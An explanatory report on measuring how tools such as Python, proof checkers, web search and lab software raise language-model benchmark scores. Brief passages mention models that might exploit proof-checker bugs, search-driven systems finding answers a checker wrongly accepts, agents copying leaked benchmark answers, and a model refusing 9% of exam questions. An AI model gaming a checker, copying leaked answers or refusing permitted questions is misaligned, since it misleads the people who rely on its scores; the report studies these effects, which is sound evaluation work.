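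| k | AIME 2024, text | AIME 2024, Python | Omni-MATH-512, text | Omni-MATH-512, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 35.9 | 51.3 |
| 8 | 80.5 | 88.3 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| 64 | 86.5 | 93.1 | 62.7 | 78.0 |
| 256 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

On the Omni-MATH problems, the model with Python did slightly better in 8 attempts than the text-only model did in 256. The model with Python solved 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model never solved, while the text-only model solved 9 (1.8%) that the model with Python never solved. On the 2024 AIME, the gap between them at 256 attempts was two problems out of 30.

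Lin and Xu's curves never crossed, and a gap remained even at large k. Earlier studies of text-only reinforcement learning, which they cite, found that training raises pass@1 but that the original model catches up and even overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts. One would expect that if training only changes how often the model produces solutions it could already reach.

It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the interpreter, because the model with Python had been trained with reinforcement learning, while the text baseline in this comparison was plain Qwen3-8B. This is a serious flaw at k = 1, since training on 10,000 problems would probably have improved a text-only model too. It matters less at k = 256, if the earlier studies are right that such training adds little there. Testing the trained model without its interpreter would have helped separate the two effects.

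The token limit also puts the text model at a disadvantage, because the model fails any problem that needs 20,000 tokens of working. The theory of feasible support predicts this, but the model might solve some of the 79 problems with a larger token budget. Failing a problem 256 times also doesn't prove that the model can't solve it.

Lin and Xu then asked whether Python helps only on problems that are really programming exercises. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate the "algorithmic friendliness" of each Omni-MATH problem from 1 to 5, given the problem and an outline of its solution. A 5 meant that a textbook algorithm solves the problem directly, a 3 meant that computation works only after a significant mathematical insight, and a 1 meant that computation can't solve it at all. The gap between the model with Python and the one without was widest on problems rated 4 and above. On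 problems rated 2.5 and below, the model with Python still led by about nine points at 256 attempts.

A nine-point lead on problems that supposedly don't suit computation is surprising. A single model rated the problems after seeing one solution to each, so some "unfriendly" problems may have a computational solution that differs from the official one. The difference in training could also account for part of the lead. But sample runs show the interpreter doing more than arithmetic. In one problem, the task is to count the pairs (m, n), each up to 100, for which a certain polygon with m sides of one length and n of another fits inside a circle of a given size. The model turned the geometry into an equation in text, found no way to solve it by hand, and wrote a program that looked for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs and counted 940. In another run, the model guessed from a special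 case that the answer was √3, tried other cases numerically, and then went back to algebra for a general argument.

Calling a tool more often doesn't necessarily produce more correct answers. Lin and Xu modified the training method so that the model made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and called Python 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME did not measurably change.

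### The same model with the interpreter on and off

Letting code do the calculation is an older idea than these training methods. In 2022, Gao, Madaan and colleagues introduced program-aided language models, or PAL. Their prompts contained worked examples with the reasoning steps written as code. The model wrote a program in the same style, and the interpreter's output was the answer. PAL needed no extra training, but the model didn't see the output, so it couldn't react to it. Newer systems add each result to the model's context, which allows the trial and error in Lin and Xu's examples.

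Cheng and colleagues ran the comparison that Lin and Xu's experiment lacks. They trained two Qwen models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, to use Python, then tested the same weights with and without Python. The models attempted each problem eight times, with a limit of 80,000 tokens per attempt. The scores are average accuracy in percent.

| Test | 4B, text | 4B, Python | 30B, text | 30B, Python |
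|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 58.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 61.0 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

Python added between 8 and 17.5 points in every case. On the AIME, the smaller model gained more points, but the larger one gained more in log-odds (2.7 against 2.0). The larger model's failures fell from 26 in 240 attempts to 2, while the smaller model's fell from 50 to 8. APEX, a set of olympiad problems on which most open models score close to zero, comes closest here to showing a change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding. The 30B model solved none of its problems in text alone.

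These figures may slightly overstate the tool's benefit, because training for tool use can weaken a model's text-only performance. The 4B model scored 82.5% on the AIME in text before the training, and measured from that score, its gain is 14.2 points instead of 17.5. The 30B model did as well or better in text after the training on all five tests, so a weakened baseline doesn't explain its gain.

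Cheng and colleagues also had a model label the purpose of the code in the 30B model's correct runs. Exploration, such as working out small cases to find a pattern or searching through many possibilities, was more common than plain arithmetic. Like Lin and Xu, they found that problems with a computational core gain more from Python than problems that depend on a conceptual insight, although Lin and Xu's nine points suggest that the second kind gains something too.

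### Many attempts and a checker

Researchers can compute pass@k because they have an answer key to check each attempt against. A user who doesn't know the answer has 256 attempts and no way to choose among them. When a test suite, a simulator or a proof checker can identify a correct attempt, pass@k becomes a success rate the user can achieve.

A checker can produce a very large gain. For independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate of each. A model with p = 0.2% would score near zero on an ordinary test, but with a perfect checker it succeeds 2% of the time with 10 attempts, 18% with 100 and 86% with 1,000. A model that is right only twice in a million attempts succeeds just 0.2% of the time with 1,000 attempts. So a checker can let one model usually solve a problem that another almost never solves, even when no ordinary test would detect a difference between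 them.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and putting a benchmark average into it gives results that are far too high. On Omni-MATH-512, the text-only model's average success rate was 35.9%. If its chance of success had been the same on every problem, it would have solved 97% of them within eight attempts. It solved 51.5%, because it nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves others.

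Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 1% of wrong ones, and the model is again right 0.2% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the checker would accept about 2 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so only about one accepted answer in six would be correct. More attempts wouldn't improve that share, since 10,000 would yield about 20 right answers among 120 accepted. For nine in ten accepted answers to be correct, the checker could accept only about one wrong answer in 4,500.

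With the same 1% checker, 96% of accepted answers are correct when the model is right 20% of the time. A mediocre checker therefore works well for a strong model but poorly for a weak one.

The calculation treats the checker's mistakes as random. A system that searches for high scores will tend to find the bad answers that the checker rates highly, so the checker's error rate in use can be much higher than on a random sample.

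### Evolving programs against a score

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was an early system of this kind. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it as a language model combined with an evolutionary search and an automatic evaluator. The model wrote programs, the evaluator ran and scored them, and the better ones served as starting points for the next round. Building on earlier programs in this way is more efficient than making independent attempts.

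AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, works in much the same way. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution. A language model writes variations on them and evaluators score the results. One of its first uses was to find schemes for multiplying small matrices with fewer multiplications. Such a scheme is hard to find but easy to check, because one can expand it and compare the result with the definition of a matrix product.

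*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives results for 54 matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known scheme for 38 of them, improved on it for 14, and fell short for two. Its scheme for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers uses 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for applying Strassen's 1969 method twice. The difference matters for large matrices because they can be divided into blocks. Using the scheme again on every block lowers the growth in the number of operations from about N^2.807 to N^2.792.

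*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a more theoretical problem, bounding the exponent ω, the smallest power for which multiplying two N×N matrices takes roughly N^ω operations. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimization program whose output is an upper bound on ω. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, so the computation needed to check candidates limited the number of attempts as much as the computation needed to run the model.

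That program is fast, and the search used it many times. But it calculates with rounded decimals, so the lowest bound the search found might come from a rounding error instead of better mathematics. The researchers therefore certified the final bound separately with a slower, exact check. They converted the solution to exact fractions and replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction, so that every constraint still held.

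ARC-AGI-2, the set of grid puzzles on which Chakravorty and colleagues found large gains from a Python session, has a weaker built-in check, since a program that captures a puzzle's rule must at least reproduce the example grids. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a method for evolving such programs. The search for each puzzle starts with a function that returns its input unchanged. A language model then rewrites a program from the population, using feedback that highlights the cells the program got wrong, for up to 16 rounds. A quarter of the time, the model combines three programs instead of revising one.

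| Model | Alone (%) | With code evolution (%) | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1 | 34.0 | +21.9 | +1.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0 | 61.4 | +27.4 | +1.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1 | 95.1 | +7.0 | +0.96 |

The three gains differ widely in percentage points but are fairly close in log-odds, where the weakest model gains most. They come from the whole method, though, since evolution also gives the model many more chances to think than a single run does. Imbue put the cost at $2.42 to $8.71 per puzzle.

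Imbue also shows how the checker fails. Infinitely many programs can reproduce a handful of examples but give different outputs for the test grid. In one puzzle, the dividing line is red in all three examples but yellow in one test grid and green in another. A program that looks for red passes every example and fails the test. Imbue therefore based only 90% of a program's score on the examples. The other 10% was an educated guess at which passing programs were wrong. A model's judgment of whether the rule would carry over to the test grids counted for 7%, and the simplicity of the code for 3%. Among programs that passed all the examples, the simpler ones were slightly more likely to be right.

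### Proof checkers

Proof checkers come closest to never accepting a bad answer. Lean, the one AI developers use most, is a programming language in which mathematicians can write statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, regardless of how someone found the proof.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as about 17 million lines of Lean with no comments and no paper. A prose version had run past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

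A proof checker let mathematicians accept the proof in about a day. They would have had no practical way to accept such a proof without one. Alpöge's timeline for finding the proof runs from October 6 to November 16. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent kernel checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Volunteers still had to rule out the ways a Lean file can compile without proving what its author says it proves. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria. The formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement used here was a definition that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The code must compile. It must prove that exact statement, which two separate programs confirmed. Finally,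 the proof must be valid, which Lean's kernel and several independent checkers confirmed.

The independent checkers matter because kernels have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike of them in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, but Breitner had not seen a model do so unless asked. Breitner wrote one of the checkers that volunteers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

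A Lean proof certifies only the Lean statement. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of another AI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, did not correspond to the written proof published alongside it. The successful check therefore did not verify the written argument. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because Alpöge published only the Lean code and withheld the prose version.

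*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) measured how often models could resolve open conjectures, which a single spectacular proof can't show. It used 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, all already translated into Lean. The models had to prove each conjecture or its negation, using Lean, Python and a computer algebra system, with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, or 30%, at an average cost of about $10 each. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention before, but they were open, so no model could have memorized the answers.

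Here the checker works during the attempt as well as at the end. A model writes part of a proof, compiles it, reads the errors and revises, until Lean accepts the proof or the budget runs out. Every run had Lean, so the benchmark has no unaided score from which to calculate uplift. It does show that the checker alone doesn't determine the result. AlphaProof Nexus, an elaborate Google DeepMind system that evolves partial proofs and can call a specialized theorem prover, had resolved 44 of the same conjectures at a similar cost per success. Adamczewski takes this as evidence for giving models simple tools and letting them decide how to use them. However, the model inside AlphaProof Nexus was two or three months older than the two strongest models in the $50 test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

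The share of resolved conjectures rose by only about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. On a random subset of 100, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% with $200 per conjecture. If every conjecture had been equally hard, a tenfold increase from a budget that resolved 10% of them would have raised the share to about 65%. The actual gain was smaller because, as with Omni-MATH, difficulty varies enormously from one problem to the next.

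False acceptances came mainly from the translation into Lean. Adamczewski ran the final check on a separate machine image that the model couldn't touch, so tampering was unlikely to work. But a conjecture with a mistake in its formal statement may be much easier to settle than the original conjecture. A human reviewer found no such mistakes among the 44 statements that AlphaProof Nexus had resolved, and nobody had checked the rest. If 10 of the 492 statements had mistakes that made them easy, the error rate would be 2% in the whole set but could be 7% among the 147 successes.

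Adamczewski also gave some of the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It made no difference to how many conjectures they resolved.

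## Search and retrieval

Adamczewski's library of papers probably made no difference because none of the papers contained the missing proofs. Search helps when someone has written down the answer, or a fact that leads to it, and the model doesn't already know it.

To search, the model writes a query, which the harness passes to a search engine. The engine ranks the pages or passages in its index by how well they match the query. Some engines compare words, while others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes for each passage so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. These engines also compute an embedding for the query and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. The harness then puts the top results into the context, often as titles and short extracts, and the model can open a page, write another query or answer. In the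 harness that *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes, a search returns up to ten results, a second tool fetches whole pages, and the agent can continue for up to 250 steps within a context of 256,000 tokens.

### Finding the passage and using it

Let f be the chance that the search finds a passage with the needed information, u the chance that the model answers correctly once it has that passage, and c the chance that it answers correctly when the search has failed. The tool-assisted score is then

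p₁ = f·u + (1 − f)·c.

In the simplest case, a failed search does no harm and c equals the unaided score p₀. The uplift is then f(u − p₀), so search helps a lot only if it often finds the passage and the model would usually have been wrong without it. The examples below use invented percentages.

| Case | p₀ | f | u | c | p₁ | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure fact, easy to find | 2 | 80 | 90 | 2 | 72.4 | +70.4 |
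| Famous fact, easy to find | 90 | 80 | 95 | 90 | 94.0 | +4.0 |
| Obscure fact, hard to find | 2 | 2 | 90 | 2 | 3.8 | +1.8 |
| Misleading results | 60 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 48.0 | −12.0 |

The score for the easy-to-find obscure fact is 72.4% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.02). Search works just as often for the famous fact but adds little because the model already knew it, and the score is 94% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9). The model doesn't know the hard-to-find fact and search almost never finds it, so the score is only 3.8% (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.02).

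In the last case, the search usually fails, and the pages it returns cause the model to miss questions it would otherwise have got right. The score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 48%, which is 12 points lower than without search. Search breaks even when f = (p₀ − c)/(u − c), so here it would have to find the right page half the time to match the score without search.

The formula f(u − p₀) can greatly overestimate the uplift when f and p₀ are averages over all questions, because famous facts are both easier to find and easier to remember. Suppose half the questions are about famous facts, which the model knows 90% of the time (p₀) and search finds 95% of the time (f). The other half are about obscure facts, with 2% known and 10% found. If u is 95% for both halves and failed searches do no harm, the true uplift is 7 points, but the formula gives 26 points when average values of f and p₀ are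 used.

### BrowseComp

OpenAI's 2025 benchmark BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search* (2025), the question writers started with a fact and described it through several characteristics, each of which fits many things. One question asks for the name of a learning institution, with clues that include a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. A proposed answer is easy to check, but finding one can require visiting tens or hundreds of websites. The writers also made sure that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for five Google searches.

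The question writers for OpenAI's browsing benchmark aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes, but many turned out to be much harder. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that people attempted 1,255 of the questions and answered 29.2% within two hours. Of those answers, 86.4% matched the official ones, so people got about a quarter of the questions right.

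The first two scores below come from Wells (2026), in *What Is BrowseComp?*, and the other two from Weights & Biases.

| Model | Browsing | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 1.9 |
| o1, a reasoning model | No | Nearly 10 |
| Deep Research | Yes | 51.5 |

Deep Research ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had optimized for web browsing (OpenAI, *Deep Research System Card*, 2025). Its training included tasks like those in BrowseComp.

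Only the two GPT-4o scores measure tool uplift, because only they compare the same model with and without a browser. The browser added 1.3 percentage points, raising the number of correct answers from roughly 8 to 24. This tripled the success rate, a log-odds gain of 1.17, which is not far below what MiniMax M2.1 gained from Python on ARC-AGI-2. But GPT-4o with the browser still failed 98% of the questions, and o1 scored about five times as high without one.

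The formula suggests that GPT-4o, despite having web access, rarely found the right page. If it answered correctly 90% of the time once it had that page, and failed searches did no harm, it found the page for only about 1.5% of questions. Deep Research, which also had web access, found it for about 52%, assuming the same 90% accuracy and a guessed score of 10% without a browser.

Persistence can account for a lot of this. If each query independently had a 5% chance of finding the page, 50 queries would find it 92% of the time. But real agents waste many of their attempts. *LiveBrowseComp* found that they often just reword the same query after a failed search.

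Wells calls Deep Research's result an 85-fold improvement, measured against GPT-4o without a browser. The two systems differ in model, reasoning, training and tools. Separating the effects of these differences would require at least a score for the Deep Research model with its browser turned off.

The selection of questions also pushed GPT-4o's scores down. Before accepting a question, the writers checked that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), o1 and an early version of Deep Research couldn't solve it. On SimpleQA, an older set of short factual questions, GPT-4o with browsing already scored so high that the test could measure little further progress. The 1.3-point gain from browsing therefore applies to questions that require long searches, and browsing helped the same model far more on ordinary ones.

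Agents now answer most BrowseComp questions correctly. In September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%. Scores at this level still depend on how the harness organizes the work. R&D World reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, so using a team cut failures by almost half.

### What the model knew before it searched

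A high BrowseComp score no longer proves that a model is good at searching. *LiveBrowseComp* gave six recent models four attempts at each question without any tools, and counted a question as correct if any attempt was right. The models answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of BrowseComp from memory.

MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them, a gain of 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4 points, rising from 20.4% to 69.8%. Tools therefore narrowed the gap between the two models from about 24 points to about three.

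The researchers attribute the unaided scores mainly to broad knowledge. But BrowseComp has been public since 2025, so some models may have trained on its questions and answers. MiniMax scored 19 points higher than Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, which makes this a real possibility.

They also measured c directly, using BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with its own fixed collection of documents. They deleted every document that supported a correct answer. The agents could still search but found only irrelevant or deceptively similar documents. This sets f to zero, so the remaining score is c.

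Across the six models, the average share of questions answered correctly at least once in four attempts fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with this impaired search. Every model got worse. Without MiniMax, which fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, the average still dropped from 22.5% to 5.8%. Searching made the models miss many questions they could answer without tools.

Search can still help on such questions. With c at 6.2%, p₀ at 26.1% and u at 90%, it breaks even if it finds the evidence about 24% of the time, and good agents find it much more often. The test also gives no credit to an agent that searches, finds no support and declines to answer, though many users would prefer that to an unsupported guess.

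Agents also overlook evidence they find. For all four models in this analysis, evidence from a supporting document appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within three rounds of the search that returned it less than a third of the time. This rate is lower than u because an agent can retrieve the same evidence several times and needs to use it only once. GLM 5.1 used supporting evidence 24.7% of the time by this measure but scored 68.0% on BrowseComp. By the formula, p₁ can't be higher than both u and c, so u must have been much higher than 24.7%.

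More than half of the agents' queries came from ideas in their own reasoning instead of leads in the documents. The researchers see this as a sign that agents use the web to confirm what they already suspect. That approach is sensible for questions designed to have answers that are hard to find but easy to verify, since search can check a guess the way a test suite checks code. It fails when the model has no good guess to check.

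### Questions about the last 90 days

To prevent guessing, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depended on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. The answer to one is WorkTime, a software product with a security flaw, which must be identified from three further clues: its name refers to a measure of work, the World Health Organization once published a report on that measure, and the name of the product's Canadian maker contains a word for a nesting bird.

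Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The table shows average accuracy (%) over four attempts for five of the 11 models when they could search.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

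The abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the drops across all 11 models range from 14 to 36 points. DeepSeek v3.2 scored lowest of the 11 on BrowseComp but beat five of the others on the new questions.

People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. This supports the view that the models did worse on the new set because they could rely less on memory. But directly recalled answers can't account for the whole drop, because GLM 5.1 lost 34.1 points and could answer only 23.3% of BrowseComp-Plus from memory, even with four attempts. Prior knowledge probably also makes searches more successful, because a model with partial knowledge of a subject can search for the relevant names. In the formula, prior knowledge therefore raises f as well as c. The models' search engine may also have been worse than the one people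 used at finding recent, obscure pages.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Many questions on Humanity's Last Exam depend more on reasoning than on finding a missing fact, and search adds less there than on BrowseComp, as expected. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview gained 7.9 points on the exam from tools, or 0.33 in log-odds.

The gap between the tool-assisted and unaided scores has since narrowed to 5.5 points for Mythos 5 and, by September, to 4.1 points (0.18 in log-odds) for Claude Fable 5.1. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1, the unaided score rose by 4.1 points and the tool-assisted score by only 0.3.

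Newer models may have learned during training more of what earlier models had to look up. Some of that knowledge could come from pages about the exam itself, which has been public since early 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Fable 5.1 a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, over a year later. The remaining questions may also be ones that tools can't help with, either because they require an insight or because the official answer is wrong. Chance may also play a part, since the standard error of a single score on 2,500 questions is about one point.

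Differences between testers can be as large as the tool gain. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis got 53% for Fable 5, which refused 9% of the questions. Anthropic's figures are 57.8% without tools and 63.8% with them. A fair estimate of the tool gain therefore needs scores with and without tools from the same tester.

The first big jump on this exam came in February 2025, when OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* reported 26.6% for Deep Research with browsing and Python, against 9.1% for o1 and 13.0% for o3-mini at its high setting. This wasn't a matched pair either, because o1 and o3-mini are different models from Deep Research.

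Artificial Analysis has since moved the exam to its list of legacy tests (*Intelligence Benchmarking*) and uses a version called HLE-Diamond. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

### How much of the gain comes from search

Anthropic lists Humanity's Last Exam under "agentic search", but Mythos Preview also had code execution and compaction, either of which could have raised its score. Some of Deep Research's largest gains over o1 were in mathematics, where Python or better reasoning may have helped more than web access.

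Measuring what search contributed would take four runs with the same token budget and memory management. Suppose the results were as follows.

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 57% | 62% |
| Code | 61% | 65% |

Search adds 5 points to a model with no tools but 4 to a model that already has code, because either tool is enough to answer some questions. Dividing the full 8-point gain between search and code therefore requires a further choice, such as averaging over the two orders in which the tools can be added, which would credit search with 4.5 points and code with 3.5. The developers' published pairs give only the scores with no tools and with both tools.

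Some evidence suggests that compaction isn't essential. The *LiveBrowseComp* harness did not compact or summarize the context, yet tools raised the Humanity's Last Exam scores of MiniMax M2.5, Seed 2.0 and Kimi K2.6 by 5.8, 8.0 and 9.0 points. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. The harness also included a Python interpreter, so these gains can't be attributed to search alone either.

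### Answers leaked on the web

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers spread to websites, where a model with a search engine can find them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leak. In the mildest, the address of a search result contains the benchmark's name or a question number, which draws the agent towards pages about the test. In the second, the agent finds material about the question that narrows down the possible answers. In the worst, it finds a page with both the question and the official answer, which it can simply copy.

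Benchmark answers that leak onto the web raise the tool-assisted score and so exaggerate uplift. If they leak into the training data, they can also raise the unaided score, which tends to make uplift look smaller.

*Humanity's Last Exam* describes defences for Mythos Preview much like those OpenAI used on its own models: blocked sites, a second model to read every transcript, and no credit for leaked answers. Anthropic published the list of blocked sites for Fable 5.1, so other testers can use it.

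A blocklist can't cover copies that nobody has noticed, and a reviewer may miss a hint that the model used without mentioning it, so leaks can still inflate the score. Marking leaked answers wrong biases the score downward, because the model might have solved some of those questions without the leak. If 2% of the questions leaked and the model would have got 65% of them right anyway, marking them all wrong would lower the score by 1.3 points, almost a third of Fable 5.1's gain from tools.

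Testers can avoid the open web by using a fixed collection of documents, as BrowseComp-Plus does, but searching such a collection is a different task from searching the web. They can also write new questions, but these go out of date quickly. *LiveBrowseComp* appeared in May 2026 with questions about the preceding 90 days, and Fable 5.1's training data, which runs to June, already covers that period.

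## Chemistry and biology agents

A search engine only returns pages, so the model still has to work out an answer. Some chemistry and biology software solves much more of the problem. A reaction planner takes a target molecule and returns a route for making it, and a protein-design program proposes molecules nobody has made before. When a language model runs such software and the experiment succeeds, the success could be due to the model, the software, or the people who chose the task and wrote the instructions.

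### ChemCrow

Chemistry software usually reads molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text. Acetonitrile, a common solvent, is written CC#N. In 2023, GPT-4 could not reliably turn a systematic chemical name into the right structure. Bran, Cox and colleagues connected GPT-4 to 18 expert-designed tools and named the system ChemCrow (*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, 2024; preprint 2023).

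Some of the tools search the web, the scientific literature, or databases of prices and patents. Others calculate properties such as molecular weight. Two use IBM's neural networks, one to predict the product of a reaction and one to plan a route to a target molecule. Another sends instructions to RoboRXN, IBM's remote-controlled robotic laboratory. A request for an insect repellent goes through these steps:

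1. The harness gives GPT-4 the request, along with each tool's name, purpose and input format.
2. GPT-4 works in the ReAct cycle of thought, tool call and result, and repeats it until the task is finished.
3. GPT-4 uses the search and name-conversion tools to settle on a molecule and get its SMILES string.
4. A safety tool automatically checks the molecule against lists of controlled chemicals. A match ends the run.
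5. IBM's planner finds a route to the molecule and converts it into instructions for the robot.
6. The platform checks the instructions and may reject them, for example because a step has too little solvent. A language model revises them until they pass.
7. The user gives permission, and the robot carries out the synthesis.

ChemCrow successfully synthesized the insect repellent DEET and three known catalysts this way. Bran and colleagues write that someone with the same tools could probably have gotten the same result by using them one at a time, but they didn't test this by running the tools without GPT-4. The planner supplied most of the chemistry. GPT-4 chose which tools to call and repaired the instructions, work that would otherwise have taken a person's time.

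ChemCrow also helped find a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of a particular colour. Given a data set and a target wavelength of 369 nanometres, it cleaned the data, trained a small statistical model on it and suggested a molecule. Researchers then made the molecule and found that its absorption peaked at 336 nanometres, 33 below the target. People had chosen both the goal and the candidates.

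### Chemists and a language model disagree

To measure what the tools added, Bran and colleagues gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools, which they prompted to act as an expert chemist. Four chemists graded each pair of answers, and so did a language model told to grade like a teacher.

The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* gives ChemCrow's accuracy as 9.24 out of 10, against 4.79 for GPT-4 alone. The language-model grader rated GPT-4 alone higher. GPT-4's answers were fluent and looked complete, and the grader lacked the chemistry knowledge to detect that many were wrong. If the researchers had relied on the automatic grader, they would have concluded that the tools made the answers worse.

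The chemists gave ChemCrow and GPT-4 alone similar marks for quality of reasoning, which makes sense because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both. GPT-4 alone did better on a few easy tasks, such as explaining how to make paracetamol or DEET, whose recipes are common in its training data. So for DEET, the first molecule ChemCrow made in the laboratory, GPT-4 already knew the chemistry but needed a robot to carry out the synthesis.

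The researchers told ChemCrow to prefer its tools to its own knowledge, which may have lowered its scores on familiar molecules. But they also worked with chemists to design tasks that would exercise chemistry tools, which gives ChemCrow an advantage, and they acknowledge that the selection may be biased. The comparison therefore measures uplift on 14 tasks where one would expect it to be large.

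### Coscientist

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, another GPT-4 system from around the same time. Its central module is a copy of GPT-4 that can use four commands. GOOGLE passes a question to a second language model, which searches the web and returns what it finds. PYTHON runs code, DOCUMENTATION finds the relevant parts of an equipment manual, and EXPERIMENT sends a program to laboratory hardware.

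The manuals gave GPT-4 information that it could not have learned in training. The robot's heater-shaker, for example, came out after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 also didn't know the programming language of Emerald Cloud Lab, a laboratory that customers operate remotely. With the documentation, it wrote code that ran there successfully, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample, which can affect the measurement.

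In the main experiment, Coscientist had to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. It searched the web for the conditions, chose ingredients from a plate of stock solutions, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. The program contained a command that didn't exist, so Coscientist looked up the correct one in the manual, and the corrected program ran. Chemical analysis detected the intended product of each reaction.

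People chose the reactions, stocked the plate and moved plates by hand, but made no decisions during the run. In an easier task, however, Coscientist needed their guidance. It had to work out which wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid from measurements of the light they absorbed, and succeeded only after people prompted it to think about how different colours absorb light.

Boiko and colleagues measured the effect of web search separately. They asked several models how to make seven common compounds and graded the answers from 1 to 5, with anything below 3 a failure. GPT-4 with search got full marks in every trial for four of the compounds and was the only system to reach a 3 on ibuprofen. But on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, it scored below some models without search. Both are very familiar compounds, so this fits the ChemCrow result for paracetamol and DEET. The researchers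 say the grading was subjective, and seven compounds is a small sample.

Their last comparison set GPT-4 against a tool instead of giving it one. In a kind of game, GPT-4 had 20 turns to find the conditions that gave a reaction its highest yield. Chemists had already measured every combination, so the researchers could look up the result of each guess. They scored a guess with yield y by its normalized advantage,

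(y − ȳ)/(y_max − ȳ),

where ȳ is the average yield over all combinations and y_max the best. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and the best combination scores 1. If the average yield were 40% and the best 90%, a guess that yielded 70% would score 0.6.

On a set of Suzuki reactions, GPT-4 beat Bayesian optimization, a standard method that chooses each trial by fitting a statistical model to earlier results. The optimizer's average score stayed near zero, perhaps partly because it spends more turns exploring, but GPT-4 also found better yields overall. The 20 turns covered about 5% of the combinations. GPT-4 might have seen the data in training, although the researchers think its first guesses would then have been better.

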